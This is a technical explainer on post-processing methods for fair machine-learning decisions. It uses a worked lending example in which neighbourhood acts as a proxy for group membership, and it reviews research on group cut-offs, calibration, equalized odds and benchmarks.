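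Medical researchers use the same tools. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies group cut-offs to predictions about treatment for opioid addiction, and uses a mixture of cut-offs where fixed ones cannot meet the requirement. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, first rescales each group's scores to improve calibration, without changing the order of patients within the group. It then searches for group cut-offs that reduce the gap in error rates while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy.

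### What group cut-offs need

To fit the cut-offs, the lender needs past applicants' scores, groups and outcomes. Demographic parity doesn't require the outcomes, although they help in choosing the approval rate that costs the lender least. The lender needs only totals, not the features, but the totals have to be accurate for each group. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, derive a bound on the gap that sampling error can leave, which is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. For the same amount of data, the bound is ten times as large when that share is 5% as when it is 50%.

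The correction also has to help the group that is actually disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues tested six adjustment methods on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, treating the underlying model as vendor-controlled. The methods shifted disparities without consistently reducing them. Two of the implementations used group size to decide who was disadvantaged, and so favoured groups that already had an advantage.

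The lender needs to know each new applicant's group at decision time. Some organisations have this kind of information. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) corrects a face-analysis model by mapping the scores of each skin-tone group onto a common distribution, using a measure of skin tone that is available for every image. A lender with no record of race cannot do the same. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven earlier post-processing methods and variants, seven of which need the protected attribute at decision time.

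### Adjusting by an estimate of the group

When the group is unknown, a lender can estimate it. Xian and Zhao begin with two models, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts group membership. If the group is known, their rule for demographic parity is the usual one, which approves an applicant from group a when R ≥ tₐ. If it is unknown, the rule becomes

approve if R ≥ Σₐ P(A = a | x) · tₐ

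so each applicant faces a personal cut-off, a weighted average of the group cut-offs. The weights are the same probabilities that let a group-blind model use the group in the first place.

The lending example shows the consequence. Write q for the probability that an applicant with a given record and address belongs to group 1. The groups are equally large, so the optimal cut-offs move away from 0.55 by the same amount δ in opposite directions: t₀ = 0.55 − δ and t₁ = 0.55 + δ. Since R = 0.3 + 0.1·L + 0.4·q, the margin by which an applicant clears the personal cut-off is

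0.1·L + (0.4 − 2δ)·q + δ − 0.25

The original proxy dependence is the term 0.4·q. The adjustment adds −2δ·q, which is also proxy dependence because q varies only with the record and the neighbourhood, but it acts in the opposite direction. At δ = 0.2 the two terms cancel, and the bank approves everyone with a good payment record and nobody else, whatever their neighbourhood.

That leaves approval rates of 40% and 60%, because good records are more common in group 1. If the bank can accept this gap of 20 percentage points, it can stop there, and the adjustment will have removed the proxy's influence on its decisions. Full demographic parity requires δ = 0.27, which puts the group cut-offs at 0.28 and 0.82.

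| Record | Neighbourhood | Score | Personal cut-off | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favoured | 0.743 | 0.743 | 75% |
| Poor | Favoured | 0.591 | 0.673 | 0% |
| Good | Other | 0.509 | 0.427 | 100% |
| Poor | Other | 0.357 | 0.357 | 25% |

Xian and Zhao add a little random noise to the scores to decide cases where the score equals the cut-off. Fine-tuning the cut-offs produces the 75% and 25%, and the bank now approves exactly 50 people from each group. However, a favoured address lowers an applicant's chance of a loan by 25 percentage points, whatever their record, although it still has no bearing on repayment. The correction should help group 0, but the 12 members of that group with poor records and favoured addresses all had loans under the original rule and now get none. They would have kept their loans if the groups were known and the cut-off were 0.5.

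Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, reach a similar rule by asking which of the model's decisions to reverse. For demographic parity, they give each person a bias score:

s(x) = (2Ŷ − 1) · [P(A = 0 | x)/P(A = 0) − P(A = 1 | x)/P(A = 1)] / η(x)

The bracket measures how strongly the features indicate one group rather than the other. The first factor is 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. The denominator η(x) is the model's confidence in its decision, calculated as twice the probability that the decision is right, minus one. Dividing by η(x) puts the least certain decisions first, because reversing those reduces accuracy the least.

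With the 0.5 cut-off that Chen and colleagues use, the bank would refuse only applicants with a poor record and an address outside the favoured neighbourhood before any adjustment. Group 1 has the higher approval rate, so the rule first reverses the decisions with the most negative bias scores. These are the decisions for applicants with poor records, who score −5.0 in both neighbourhoods, compared with −2.9 for a good record and a favoured address and +50 for a good record elsewhere. The rule then refuses applicants with poor records from the favoured neighbourhood and approves those from elsewhere, although within each group the two are equally likely to repay.

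Chen and colleagues point out that if the features reveal the group completely, the bias-score rule becomes ordinary group cut-offs. Xian and Zhao's personal cut-offs do the same, because their weights become 0 and 1. The adjustment relies on proxies to the extent that the group has to be guessed. If an American lender guessed race from surnames and addresses, both would affect its lending decisions.

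The lender also needs data with recorded group membership to train the group predictor, though it doesn't need this information for new applicants. For equalized odds, the predictor has to estimate the outcome and the group jointly. On a dataset of only 5,278 criminal defendants, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as they tightened the requirement, and the gaps in new data were well above the level they had set. Xian and Zhao show that an imperfect group predictor can still achieve exact parity if its probabilities are right on average among people who receive the same predictions. If they are not, the remaining gap can be as large as the permitted gap plus the calibration error.

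### Corrections that read the original features

Some methods drop the restriction to the score and the group altogether. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, keep the original model and add a correction that depends on all the features:

f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x)

They fit T by minimizing the average difference between the corrected and original outputs, plus a penalty on the disparity between groups. Calculating the penalty requires group records for some people, but once fitted, T can correct anyone's score from the features alone. T can be much simpler than the model it corrects. On a census dataset, producing a full range of trade-offs between accuracy and parity took 11.7 minutes, including training the original model, compared with 85.4 minutes when repeatedly retraining the model under the same penalty.

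Two members of the same group with the same original score can now receive different corrections, so the result is not really a derived predictor. The order within the group can also change. Ţifrea and colleagues found that a correction fitted on the census data varied with marital status and family relationships even among people of the same sex, which a correction based on sex alone could not do.

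For generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, they prove that the method is equivalent to retraining. Fitting the correction and training a new model under the same penalty minimize functions that differ only by a constant, so both have the same solution. The bank's model is linear, with a score of 0.357 + 0.152·L + 0.234·N. Suppose the bank fits a linear correction with squared error and a penalty strong enough to equalize the two groups' average scores. The correction is then −0.059·L − 0.265·N plus a constant, and the corrected score is a constant plus 0.093·L − 0.031·N. Retraining the regression under that penalty would give the same coefficients. Neighbourhood again counts slightly against people in the favoured area, because lowering their scores offsets the advantage group 1 gets from its better payment records.

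Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that their method trains a new model. A neural network computes a factor from the features, and the model multiplies the old score's log-odds by that factor. A second network is trained to predict the protected attribute from the new scores, and the first is penalized when those predictions are accurate. Another penalty keeps the factor close to 1. On data about law students and criminal defendants, the method changed fewer decisions than competing methods with similar accuracy and parity.

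A buyer with no access to the model's internals may still use such methods if it has the features. One of the six adjustments that McConvey and colleagues tested trains substitute models on the college's own student data without changing the vendor's model. The contract therefore limits the college less than it seems to, but the college then has to check the substitute models for proxies too.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) runs the original model twice for each person, once with the recorded protected attribute and once with the attribute flipped, and averages the two predictions. This does not change the predictions of a group-blind model, which does not take the attribute as an input. A group-aware version of the bank's model would predict 0.3 + 0.1·L for a person as a member of group 0 and 0.7 + 0.1·L as a member of group 1, so the average is 0.5 + 0.1·L. Neighbourhood has no effect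 on this average because the group-aware model already gave it no weight.

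## What adjusted predictions leave unchanged

A lender that adjusts decisions using only the score and the group doesn't use an applicant's record or address again. The score already combines whatever the address contributed with everything else in a single number. The definition of a derived predictor determines how much of the address's contribution the lender can still remove.

### Same group, same score, same treatment

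Write the decision as Ŷ = h(R, A, U), where h is the lender's rule and U is a random draw that has nothing to do with the applicant. Take the people in group a with score r. For any features x that produce this score,

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, R = r, A = a) = P(h(r, a, U) = 1)

The right-hand side does not contain x, so the decision is independent of the features given the score and the group, as Hardt and colleagues note in their definition. Two members of the same group who score 0.6 have the same chance of a loan, even if one got that score because of a clean payment record and the other because of an address.

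Most adjustments also preserve the order of applicants within each group. With a cut-off, or a lottery between cut-offs, an applicant has at least as good a chance of approval as anyone in her group with a lower score. If the lender instead changes each group's scores with a strictly increasing function, the ranking within the group stays the same, so an applicant whose address put her ahead of someone in her own group stays ahead.

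A rule that is not increasing can change the order, and in the lending example this would solve the problem. Each of the bank's four scores corresponds to a different combination of record and neighbourhood. In past loans, 40% of people in group 0 with a score of 0.509 repaid, compared with 30% of those with 0.591. Suppose the bank replaces each score with the repayment rate at that score in that group. People in group 0 then get 0.4 for a good record and 0.3 for a poor one, and people in group 1 get 0.8 and 0.7. Neighbourhood no longer affects the score within either group, although the bank used only scores, groups and past outcomes.

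This works because people with different features never share a score. In the bank's model, a favoured address adds about as much to the score as one and a half good records. If the bank measured payment history on a continuous scale with the same weights, many applicants with favoured addresses would have the same score as people elsewhere with better histories. The bank would see only the average repayment rate at each score, so it would have to treat everyone with that score alike. The standard algorithms only move cut-offs, so they would not correct the order of applicants even in the simple example.

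### When a cut-off cancels a proxy

Suppose the score is a sum, R = s(L) + g(N), where s(L) is the contribution of the payment record and g(N) that of the neighbourhood. The lender approves a member of group a if

s(L) + g(N) ≥ tₐ

If g(N) has the same value cₐ for everyone in group a, this is the same as requiring s(L) ≥ tₐ − cₐ. The lender can set tₐ = t + cₐ, so that the same cut-off t applies to s(L) in every group and the proxy has no effect on any decision.

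Hardt and colleagues' surrogate world meets this condition, so cut-offs of t + 1 for group 1 and t − 1 for group −1 exactly cancel the surrogate's effect.

The contribution doesn't have to be additive. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) describes a model that predicts high incomes from education. Men and women with the same education deserve the same score, but because the data reflect unequal pay, women's scores are 10% lower at every level. Cut-offs of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women restore the fair decisions. Goethals and colleagues prove more generally that group cut-offs can reproduce every optimal fair decision if and only if the biased score ranks the members of each group in the fair order.

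If g(N) varies within a group, changing the group's cut-off does nothing about the variation. For two members i and j,

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = [s(Lᵢ) − s(Lⱼ)] + [g(Nᵢ) − g(Nⱼ)]

and tₐ appears nowhere in the difference. The proxy reverses their order whenever j has the better record but i gains more from the neighbourhood than j gains from the record.

In the lending example, a favoured address adds 0.234 to the score, which raises the average score by 0.047 in group 0 and 0.187 in group 1. Setting the groups' cut-offs 0.14 apart would cancel the difference between these averages, but within each group, members with a favoured address would still gain the full 0.234 over those without one. The correlation between neighbourhood and group is 0.6, so group membership accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variance in g(N), and the other 64% lies within the groups. A weaker proxy has an even larger share of its variance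 within the groups, although it usually moves the score less.

Not all of this variation leads to bad decisions. If a favoured address added only 0.1, someone with a poor record and a favoured address would score 0.457, still below the 0.509 of someone with a good record who lived elsewhere. With a cut-off between these two scores, the bank would select people entirely by payment record. Neighbourhood would matter only when the bank had to choose among people with equal records.

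### The lending example under group cut-offs

The actual contribution of 0.234 reverses the order in both groups. The table shows whom the bank approves if it makes 50 or only 20 loans in each group. The bank draws lots among people with tied scores.

| Record | Neighbourhood | Group 0: applicants | Approved, 50 loans | Approved, 20 loans | Group 1: applicants | Approved, 50 loans | Approved, 20 loans |
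|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favoured | 8 | 8 | 8 | 48 | 48 | 20 |
| Poor | Favoured | 12 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Good | Other | 32 | 30 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | Other | 48 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 loans in each group, demographic parity holds exactly. Yet in group 1 the bank refuses all 12 applicants who have good records and live outside the favoured neighbourhood, and approves 2 applicants with poor records who live inside it. Those 12 each have an 80% chance of repaying, while the 2 each have a 70% chance. Address alone still determines whether a group 1 applicant with a good record is certain to be approved or certain to be refused, as it did under the original cut-off of 0.55.

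The bank approves 20 loans in each group, a rate of 20% in both, and all 40 borrowers live in the favoured neighbourhood. In group 0, the bank selects purely by address. It lends to 20 people in that group, 12 of whom have poor records, and refuses 32 people with good ones.

The bank would have trouble noticing this in its results. If it makes 50 loans per group, it can expect borrowers to repay 58.6 of the 100, compared with 59 if it had ranked each group by payment record. If it makes 20 per group, it can expect them to repay 22.8 of the 40 instead of 24. The difference is small because the payment record predicts repayment only weakly in this example, but the applicants who lose their place to someone with a worse record still go without a loan.

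### Approval rates and error rates

A lender can always use cut-offs to equalize approval rates, as long as it may break ties at random. How many repayments it loses by doing so depends on how far apart the groups' repayment rates are. The original cut-off of 0.55 also produced 100 loans, of which the bank could expect 67.6 to be repaid, so demographic parity reduces expected repayments by 9 per 100 loans.

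The loss of accuracy can be much smaller. On census data about income, Goethals and colleagues used separate cut-offs for men and women to reduce the gap between the shares of each predicted to have high incomes from 26 percentage points to half a point. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.3%. The overall share predicted to have a high income also fell, from 24.7% to 16.7%, which would matter to a lender that had planned for a fixed number of loans.

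McConvey and colleagues applied a separate cut-off for each age group to a college's predictions of which students would succeed. The college flags students for support if their prediction is unfavourable. The original predictions were favourable for 79% to 92% of students, depending on age group, and the cut-offs brought all three groups to between 48% and 50%. Among students who did succeed, the share with a favourable prediction fell from 94–98% to 56–63%, and the gap between age groups grew from 4 to 7 percentage points. The gap in false positive rates shrank from 24 points to 3. The college would have had to flag about half its students, but its advisers can support only 8% to 25%. Much of this problem comes from their choice of 50% as the common rate, since a common rate of 85% would flag only 15% of students.

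Group cut-offs can also equalize true positive rates, and adding a lottery equalizes false positive rates as well. *KAISEN* reports that group cut-offs reduced the larger of the two gaps between groups in all 48 test runs on synthetic medical data, by 0.285 on average. In the lending example, the 50 loans per group leave true positive rates of 55.3% in group 0 and 52.4% in group 1, and false positive rates of 47.3% and 42.5%. The lottery for equalized odds makes both rates exactly equal between groups, but decisions within group 1 still depend strongly on address, the proxy. It approves 21% of group 1 applicants with a poor record and a favoured address, and only 8% of those with a good record and an address elsewhere.

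Error rates are also only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. *Machine Learning Through Post-processing* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2023) reports that post-processing can cope with historical bias in the features or outcomes, and with errors in measuring the features. Post-processing does much worse when the outcomes are mismeasured, because it uses those outcomes to fit the correction.

### Ranking accuracy

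A score can order the members of one group more accurately than those of another. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. The bank's score has an AUC of 0.536 within group 0 and 0.545 within group 1. A strictly increasing adjustment leaves both figures unchanged. Ranking by payment record alone would raise them to 0.553 and 0.566.

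Goethals and colleagues found the same on five datasets. In the census data, the group cut-offs almost eliminated the gap in favourable predictions, but the AUC stayed at 0.811 for women and 0.826 for men. A lender could close the AUC gap by adding random noise to the scores of the group that the model ranks more accurately, but this would make predictions worse for that group and help nobody in the other.

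The AUC also doesn't reflect a harm that some adjustments cause. If the lender corrects only yes-or-no decisions to reach equalized odds, it reverses some of them at random within each group. Someone with a very high score can be denied a loan while someone with a low score in the same group gets one. Goethals and colleagues point out that these reversals don't change the AUC, because the scores stay the same.

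### Calibration and its conflict with equal error rates

Adjusting scores group by group can repair calibration within groups. One standard method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting function that never decreases as the score rises. For the bank's four scores, from lowest to highest, it gives 0.3, 0.373, 0.373 and 0.4 in group 0 and 0.7, 0.727, 0.727 and 0.8 in group 1. Within each group, every new score equals the repayment rate among the people who have it, so calibration is perfect. However, an applicant with a poor record and a favoured address now has the same score as one in the same group with a good record and an address elsewhere. Calibration within groups therefore doesn't show that the scores have stopped depending on the proxy.

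Recalibration can also widen the gap in approval rates. If the bank keeps its original cut-off of 0.55 after recalibration, it approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. The effect on error rates is unpredictable. In *KAISEN*, rescaling each group's scores improved calibration more than setting a separate cut-off for each group did, but it reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 of the 48 runs.

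Calibration and equalized odds conflict for a reason that Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show geometrically. Let μ be the share of a group that repays. Write F for the average score of its defaulters and M for the average of 1 − R among its repayers. These are versions of the false positive and false negative rates for scores instead of decisions. If the score is calibrated, a share R of the people with score R repay and a share 1 − R default. The defaulters' scores and the repayers' shortfalls then both add up to the same total, which per member of the group is the average of R(1 − R). So

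(1 − μ) · F = μ · M, or M = F · (1 − μ)/μ

On a graph of M against F, every calibrated score for the group lies on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − μ)/μ. Groups with different repayment rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where F and M are both zero and the score predicts perfectly. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so calibrated scores can satisfy it for these groups only if prediction is perfect.

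In the lending example, the slopes are 1.94 for group 0 and 0.32 for group 1. With calibrated scores based on the payment record alone, F is 0.336 in group 0 and 0.75 in group 1, while M is 0.653 and 0.237, respectively. These scores have no proxy dependence on neighbourhood, but they violate equalized odds by a wide margin. Requiring only approximate fairness does not help much, because *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* proves that a score can nearly satisfy all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

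A lender can sometimes keep its scores calibrated and equalize one kind of error between groups. Pleiss and colleagues do this by randomly choosing some members of the group with the lower error and replacing their scores with that group's average, which raises the group's error until it matches the other group's. They prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error, but they call the method unsatisfactory because it makes predictions strictly worse for one group and withholds information at random.

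Even this can be impossible. If the bank gave everyone in group 0 the group's average of 0.34, F would rise from 0.336 to 0.34, far short of the 0.75 in group 1. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Matching the false positive rate of Black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the group's average risk. On income data, they could equalize false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew.

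The conflict between calibration and equal error rates applies to the score itself, and decisions based on the score are less constrained. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that when a rational decision-maker uses a calibrated score, the resulting decisions can have equal error rates, though they will generally not be the most accurate decisions available.

### Equal repayment rates among approved applicants

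In the lending example, no decision rule can achieve predictive parity, because everyone in group 0 has at most a 40% chance of repaying and everyone in group 1 has at least a 70% chance. When parity is achievable, the most profitable rule that achieves it can be strange.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derive the approval rule for a lender whose approved applicants must repay at a given rate in each group. This target fixes the average profit per loan, so if that profit is positive, the lender wants to approve as many people as possible. If a group's overall repayment rate is below the target, the lender starts with the applicants most likely to repay and works down until the rate among those approved falls to the target. If a group's overall rate is above the target, approving everyone would make the rate too high, so the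 lender starts with the applicants least likely to repay and works up, refusing those most likely to repay.

In one of their simulations, a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so an unconstrained lender approves everyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The larger group has an overall repayment rate of 39%, and the smaller group, a tenth of the size, has a rate of 60%. Under predictive parity, the lender maximizes profit by approving members of the larger group whose chance is above 37% and members of the smaller group whose chance is below 84%. When the groups are equally large, the lender instead approves people above 44% in the group with the 39% repayment rate and above 8% in the other. This makes loans harder to get for the group that already had the lower repayment rate.

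The COMPAS data gave a similar result. If failing to detain a future reoffender counts as ten times worse than detaining someone who would not reoffend, the best single cut-off is a predicted risk of 15%. Requiring predictive parity changes the cut-off to 27% for white defendants and 5% for everyone else.

Some developers also require equal repayment rates among the people the lender refuses, as well as among those it approves. Baumann and colleagues prove that the most profitable rule meeting both requirements treats people unfairly within every group but one, because the lender refuses someone who is more likely to repay than someone it approves in the same group. This result doesn't depend on proxies and holds even when every predicted probability is correct.

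### Gaps between subgroups

Equal rates between groups can also hide gaps between subgroups defined by more than one protected attribute. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a rule that approves all Black men and white women but no Black women or white men. The rule approves half of each race and half of each sex, so demographic parity holds for both attributes.

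The lending example can produce the same kind of gap. With 50 loans in each group, the bank approves 62.5% of group 1 members in the favoured neighbourhood and none of those elsewhere. If the two neighbourhoods were home to different religious communities, group 1 members of one community would get no loans, even though a comparison of groups 0 and 1 would show perfect parity.

Such gaps occur in real data. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) describes predictions of reoffending in which a correction for two broad ethnic categories left gaps between men and women and among the smaller ethnic groups. It proposes training under a broader constraint instead. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that common corrections, including post-processing, often meet the requirement for each attribute separately but violate it for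 combinations of attributes. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) points out that correcting each attribute on its own does not limit how large the gap between combinations can be.

A lender that knows all the attributes can set a cut-off for each combination. In the example, separate cut-offs by religion would also cancel the effect of neighbourhood, because everyone in a subgroup would live in the same place. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024. Kearns and colleagues prove that even checking a model for disparities across a rich class of subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often work in practice.

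Some groups also have too little data for a reliable correction. One experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used training data with only about 20 people per subgroup, 5 of them with a positive outcome. An unconstrained model had statistically significant gaps in error rates for about 61 of the 221 subgroups in the test data. A lender with so little data could not estimate reliable cut-offs for most of the subgroups. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods, all of which handle one attribute at a time. Even then, one category, students whose gender was non-binary or missing from the records, had only 42 members, and a method that fits a separate correction for each group left that category's results unchanged.

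The bank could remove the influence of neighbourhood completely by setting a separate cut-off for each combination of group and neighbourhood, with the cut-off for favoured addresses 0.234 higher. This would no longer be post-processing in the standard sense, because the rule uses one of the original features. The bank would also need to know in advance that neighbourhood was the proxy and that its whole contribution to the score was unjustified.

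## When group cut-offs are enough

Group cut-offs did not work for the bank because its group-blind score ranked applicants by neighbourhood within each group. If the bank may use group membership, it can fit a better score. The case for post-processing depends on what cut-offs can do with a good score.

### The best score and the group

Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender with the best possible score loses nothing by post-processing it. The best possible score is the true chance of repaying given everything on file, including the group:

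R*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a]

Hardt and colleagues show that, among all decision rules based on the features and the group that satisfy equalized odds, at least one with the lowest expected loss uses only R* and the group. The same is true for demographic parity, equal opportunity and any other requirement that depends only on the decisions, the outcomes and the groups.

The proof works by swapping files. Suppose a lender has a complicated rule f that meets the requirement. To decide on an applicant from group a with score r, the lender picks a random file from the people in group a with score r and applies f to that file instead of hers. Everyone in the group with that score has the same chance of repaying, whatever else their file contains, so the swap doesn't change any group's approval rates, error rates or expected costs. The new rule uses only the applicant's score and group, so it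 is a derived predictor.

This argument fails for a group-blind score. Two members of the same group can then have the same score but different chances of repaying, so swapping their files changes the error rates.

No real lender knows R* exactly. Hardt and colleagues therefore bound the loss from using a fitted score R̂, assuming that a wrong decision costs at most 1:

expected loss using R̂ ≤ expected loss using R* + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*)

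For any cut-off, we can compare the share of a group's repayers who score above it under R̂ with the share who do so under R*, and do the same for the group's defaulters. The largest difference across all groups and cut-offs is d. If d is 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.028 per applicant.

For the bank's group-blind score, d is 0.64 and the bound allows an extra loss of 1.80 per applicant, which is more than the loss from getting every decision wrong. Recalibrating the score within each group, as in the previous section, lowers d to 0.4 and the bound to 1.13, which is still too high to guarantee anything. The bank would have to fit a better model to get a useful guarantee from the theorem.

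Later work extends the theorem. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives the best fair rule for decisions with more than two options, and with two options the rule reduces to cut-offs. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) covers a lender that wants repayment rates to be equal across groups, both among the people it approves and among those it refuses. The lender needs only scores calibrated within groups, a weaker condition than knowing R*. For some populations, however, no rule makes both sets of rates equal. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) treats several protected attributes at once. Its optimal cut-offs, like Xian and Zhao's, vary from person to person with the probability of belonging to each group.

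### The lending example with a group-aware score

With plenty of data, a group-aware model recovers the true chance of repaying, 0.3 + 0.1·L + 0.4·A, which does not depend on neighbourhood. A good record raises the predicted chance by only 0.1, its real contribution.

The table shows the best decisions for two requirements. For demographic parity, the bank makes 50 loans in each group. For equalized odds, it treats a bad loan as 1.22 times as costly as a missed good one, as before.

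| Group | Record | Applicants | Group-aware score | Chance of a loan, demographic parity | Chance of a loan, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good | 40 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | Poor | 60 | 0.3 | 17% | 4% |
| 1 | Good | 60 | 0.8 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | Poor | 40 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

Two applicants from the same group with the same record now have the same chance of a loan wherever they live. Neither set of decisions contains any proxy dependence. Under equalized odds, both groups have a true positive rate of 49.2% and a false positive rate of 39.0%. Wrong decisions cost the bank the equivalent of 98.7 missed good loans, compared with 100.6 for the best equalized-odds rule based on the group-blind score. By the theorem, no rule that satisfies equalized odds can cost the bank less, even if it also uses neighbourhood.

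Some would still call the bank's decisions unfair. Under demographic parity, it lends to 10 people from group 0 who each have a 30% chance of repaying and refuses 40 people from group 1 who each have a 70% chance. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* argues that post-processing inevitably treats individuals inconsistently when it enforces demographic parity on groups that differ. In this example, the inconsistency comes from demographic parity itself, because the score no longer contains a proxy effect.

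The bank needs the group both to calculate the score and to choose the cut-off. (*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* examines the alternative of using the group only during training.)

### Correcting a yes or no

The theorem requires a score, but some vendors supply only decisions. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues construct a case in which correcting even the most accurate yes-or-no rule gives a terrible result.

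Half of all applicants repay. The protected attribute A matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and a neutral feature X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. Among people with the same outcome, X is unrelated to A. When ε = 0.1, A matches the outcome 90% of the time and X matches it 80% of the time.

When the attribute and X disagree, the attribute is more likely to be right. The most accurate yes-or-no rule therefore uses only the attribute, approving everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error of 10%. This decision is the same for everyone in a group, so a correction that uses only the decision and the group cannot distinguish the people in each group who will repay from those who won't. Under equalized odds, its error can be no lower than 50%, the same as a coin toss. Approving people by X alone would give an error of 20% and satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive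 rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

Using the score avoids the problem, because the score keeps the information about X that is lost when it is rounded to a yes or no. In group 1, the chance of repaying is 97.3% when X = 1 and 69.2% when X = 0. In group 0, the chances are 30.8% and 2.7%. A lender can therefore approve exactly the people with X = 1 by setting a cut-off of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0. Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar result for models trained with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use.

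A score can lose the same information if the developer restricts the model too much, for example by allowing only one input. The best single input is again the attribute, so the score takes one value in each group and no cut-off can recover X. The mean squared error after correction is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a model that uses X alone. If the developer instead limits the total size of the coefficients, the best fair model has only a small guaranteed advantage at ε = 0.1, with an error of 0.2425 against 0.25. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers should build equalized odds into training, although their procedure still ends with a post-processing step on fresh data.

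*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) compares correcting a fixed classifier's yes-or-no decisions with altering its input data. If the classifier would always accept at least one possible applicant and always refuse another, altering the inputs can have the same effect as any correction of its decisions. Under further conditions, at least one alteration leads to fewer errors than any correction, and to a smaller gap between groups than the most accurate correction.

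The bank's original decisions depended only on address, and correcting them turned them into a coin toss. If the bank instead entered a favoured address for everyone with a good payment record and another address for everyone else, the same rule would select by payment record. The bank would in effect have built a new model and used the old one only to turn its results into decisions.

### The benchmark of Cruz and Hardt

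Whether such cases matter in practice depends on how good real scores are. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to test whether any available method beats group cut-offs. Five of their six datasets come from the American Community Survey and contain between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each. On these, the models predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. The sixth is a survey of medical spending with about 49,000 records. Race is the protected attribute in all six.

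They compared 20 methods. Four were ordinary models: logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The other 16 combined an ordinary model with one of five fairness methods, two that alter the data and three that change the training. In each experiment they trained 50 models per method with randomly chosen settings, 1,000 in total. They ran each of the five census tasks twice, once with four racial groups and once with only Black and white people, and the medical task once, for 11 experiments in total.

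Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing for two reasons. Researchers usually used post-processing to equalize error rates exactly, but let other methods leave a gap. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could appear better because its underlying model produced better scores.

Unprocessing accounts for differences between underlying models. It starts with a model trained to have similar error rates across groups and uses the group cut-offs that make its decisions as accurate as possible, however large the gap in error rates becomes. The result shows how accurate the model's scores are without the fairness requirement. Unprocessing changes little for an ordinary model, because its scores tend to be calibrated within groups, and Cruz and Hardt prove that the most accurate cut-off is then the same for every group.

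They unprocessed all 1,000 models in each experiment and selected the one that was most accurate on validation data, without considering fairness. They then set group cut-offs on this model's scores for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data. In every experiment, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Solving for the cut-offs usually took a few seconds, while two of the fairness methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model.

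Group cut-offs can reduce accuracy very little. *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*, socialfoundations' worked example for the software that Cruz and Hardt released, applies cut-offs to a random forest that predicts income. With a single cut-off, the model is 80.2% accurate on test data and has a gap in error rates of 35.5 percentage points. With group cut-offs fitted to allow a gap of 5 points, it is 79.9% accurate, although the gap on test data is 8.1 points.

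Some of the 11 experiments were easy tests. With only two racial groups, the best unconstrained model already had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 on two of them. The medical data were noisy, which made the confidence intervals wide.

On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. For commuting time and employment, it was gradient boosting on data from which a preprocessing step had removed correlations with race. For moving house, it was a model selected by a constrained search. Cruz and Hardt reason that these methods did best because they produced more accurate scores. The benchmark therefore supports applying group cut-offs to the most accurate scores available, but it does not show that developers can always ignore in-model debiasing.

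Cruz and Hardt do not state whether race was an input. The example for their software includes the race code in the data, and its option for removing the protected attribute is off by default. The standard inputs for the income task in socialfoundations' *Example*, which documents a related package, also include sex and race. The models were therefore probably group-aware, which is the case the optimality theorem covers. A lender that must keep race out of its model can't assume the result applies.

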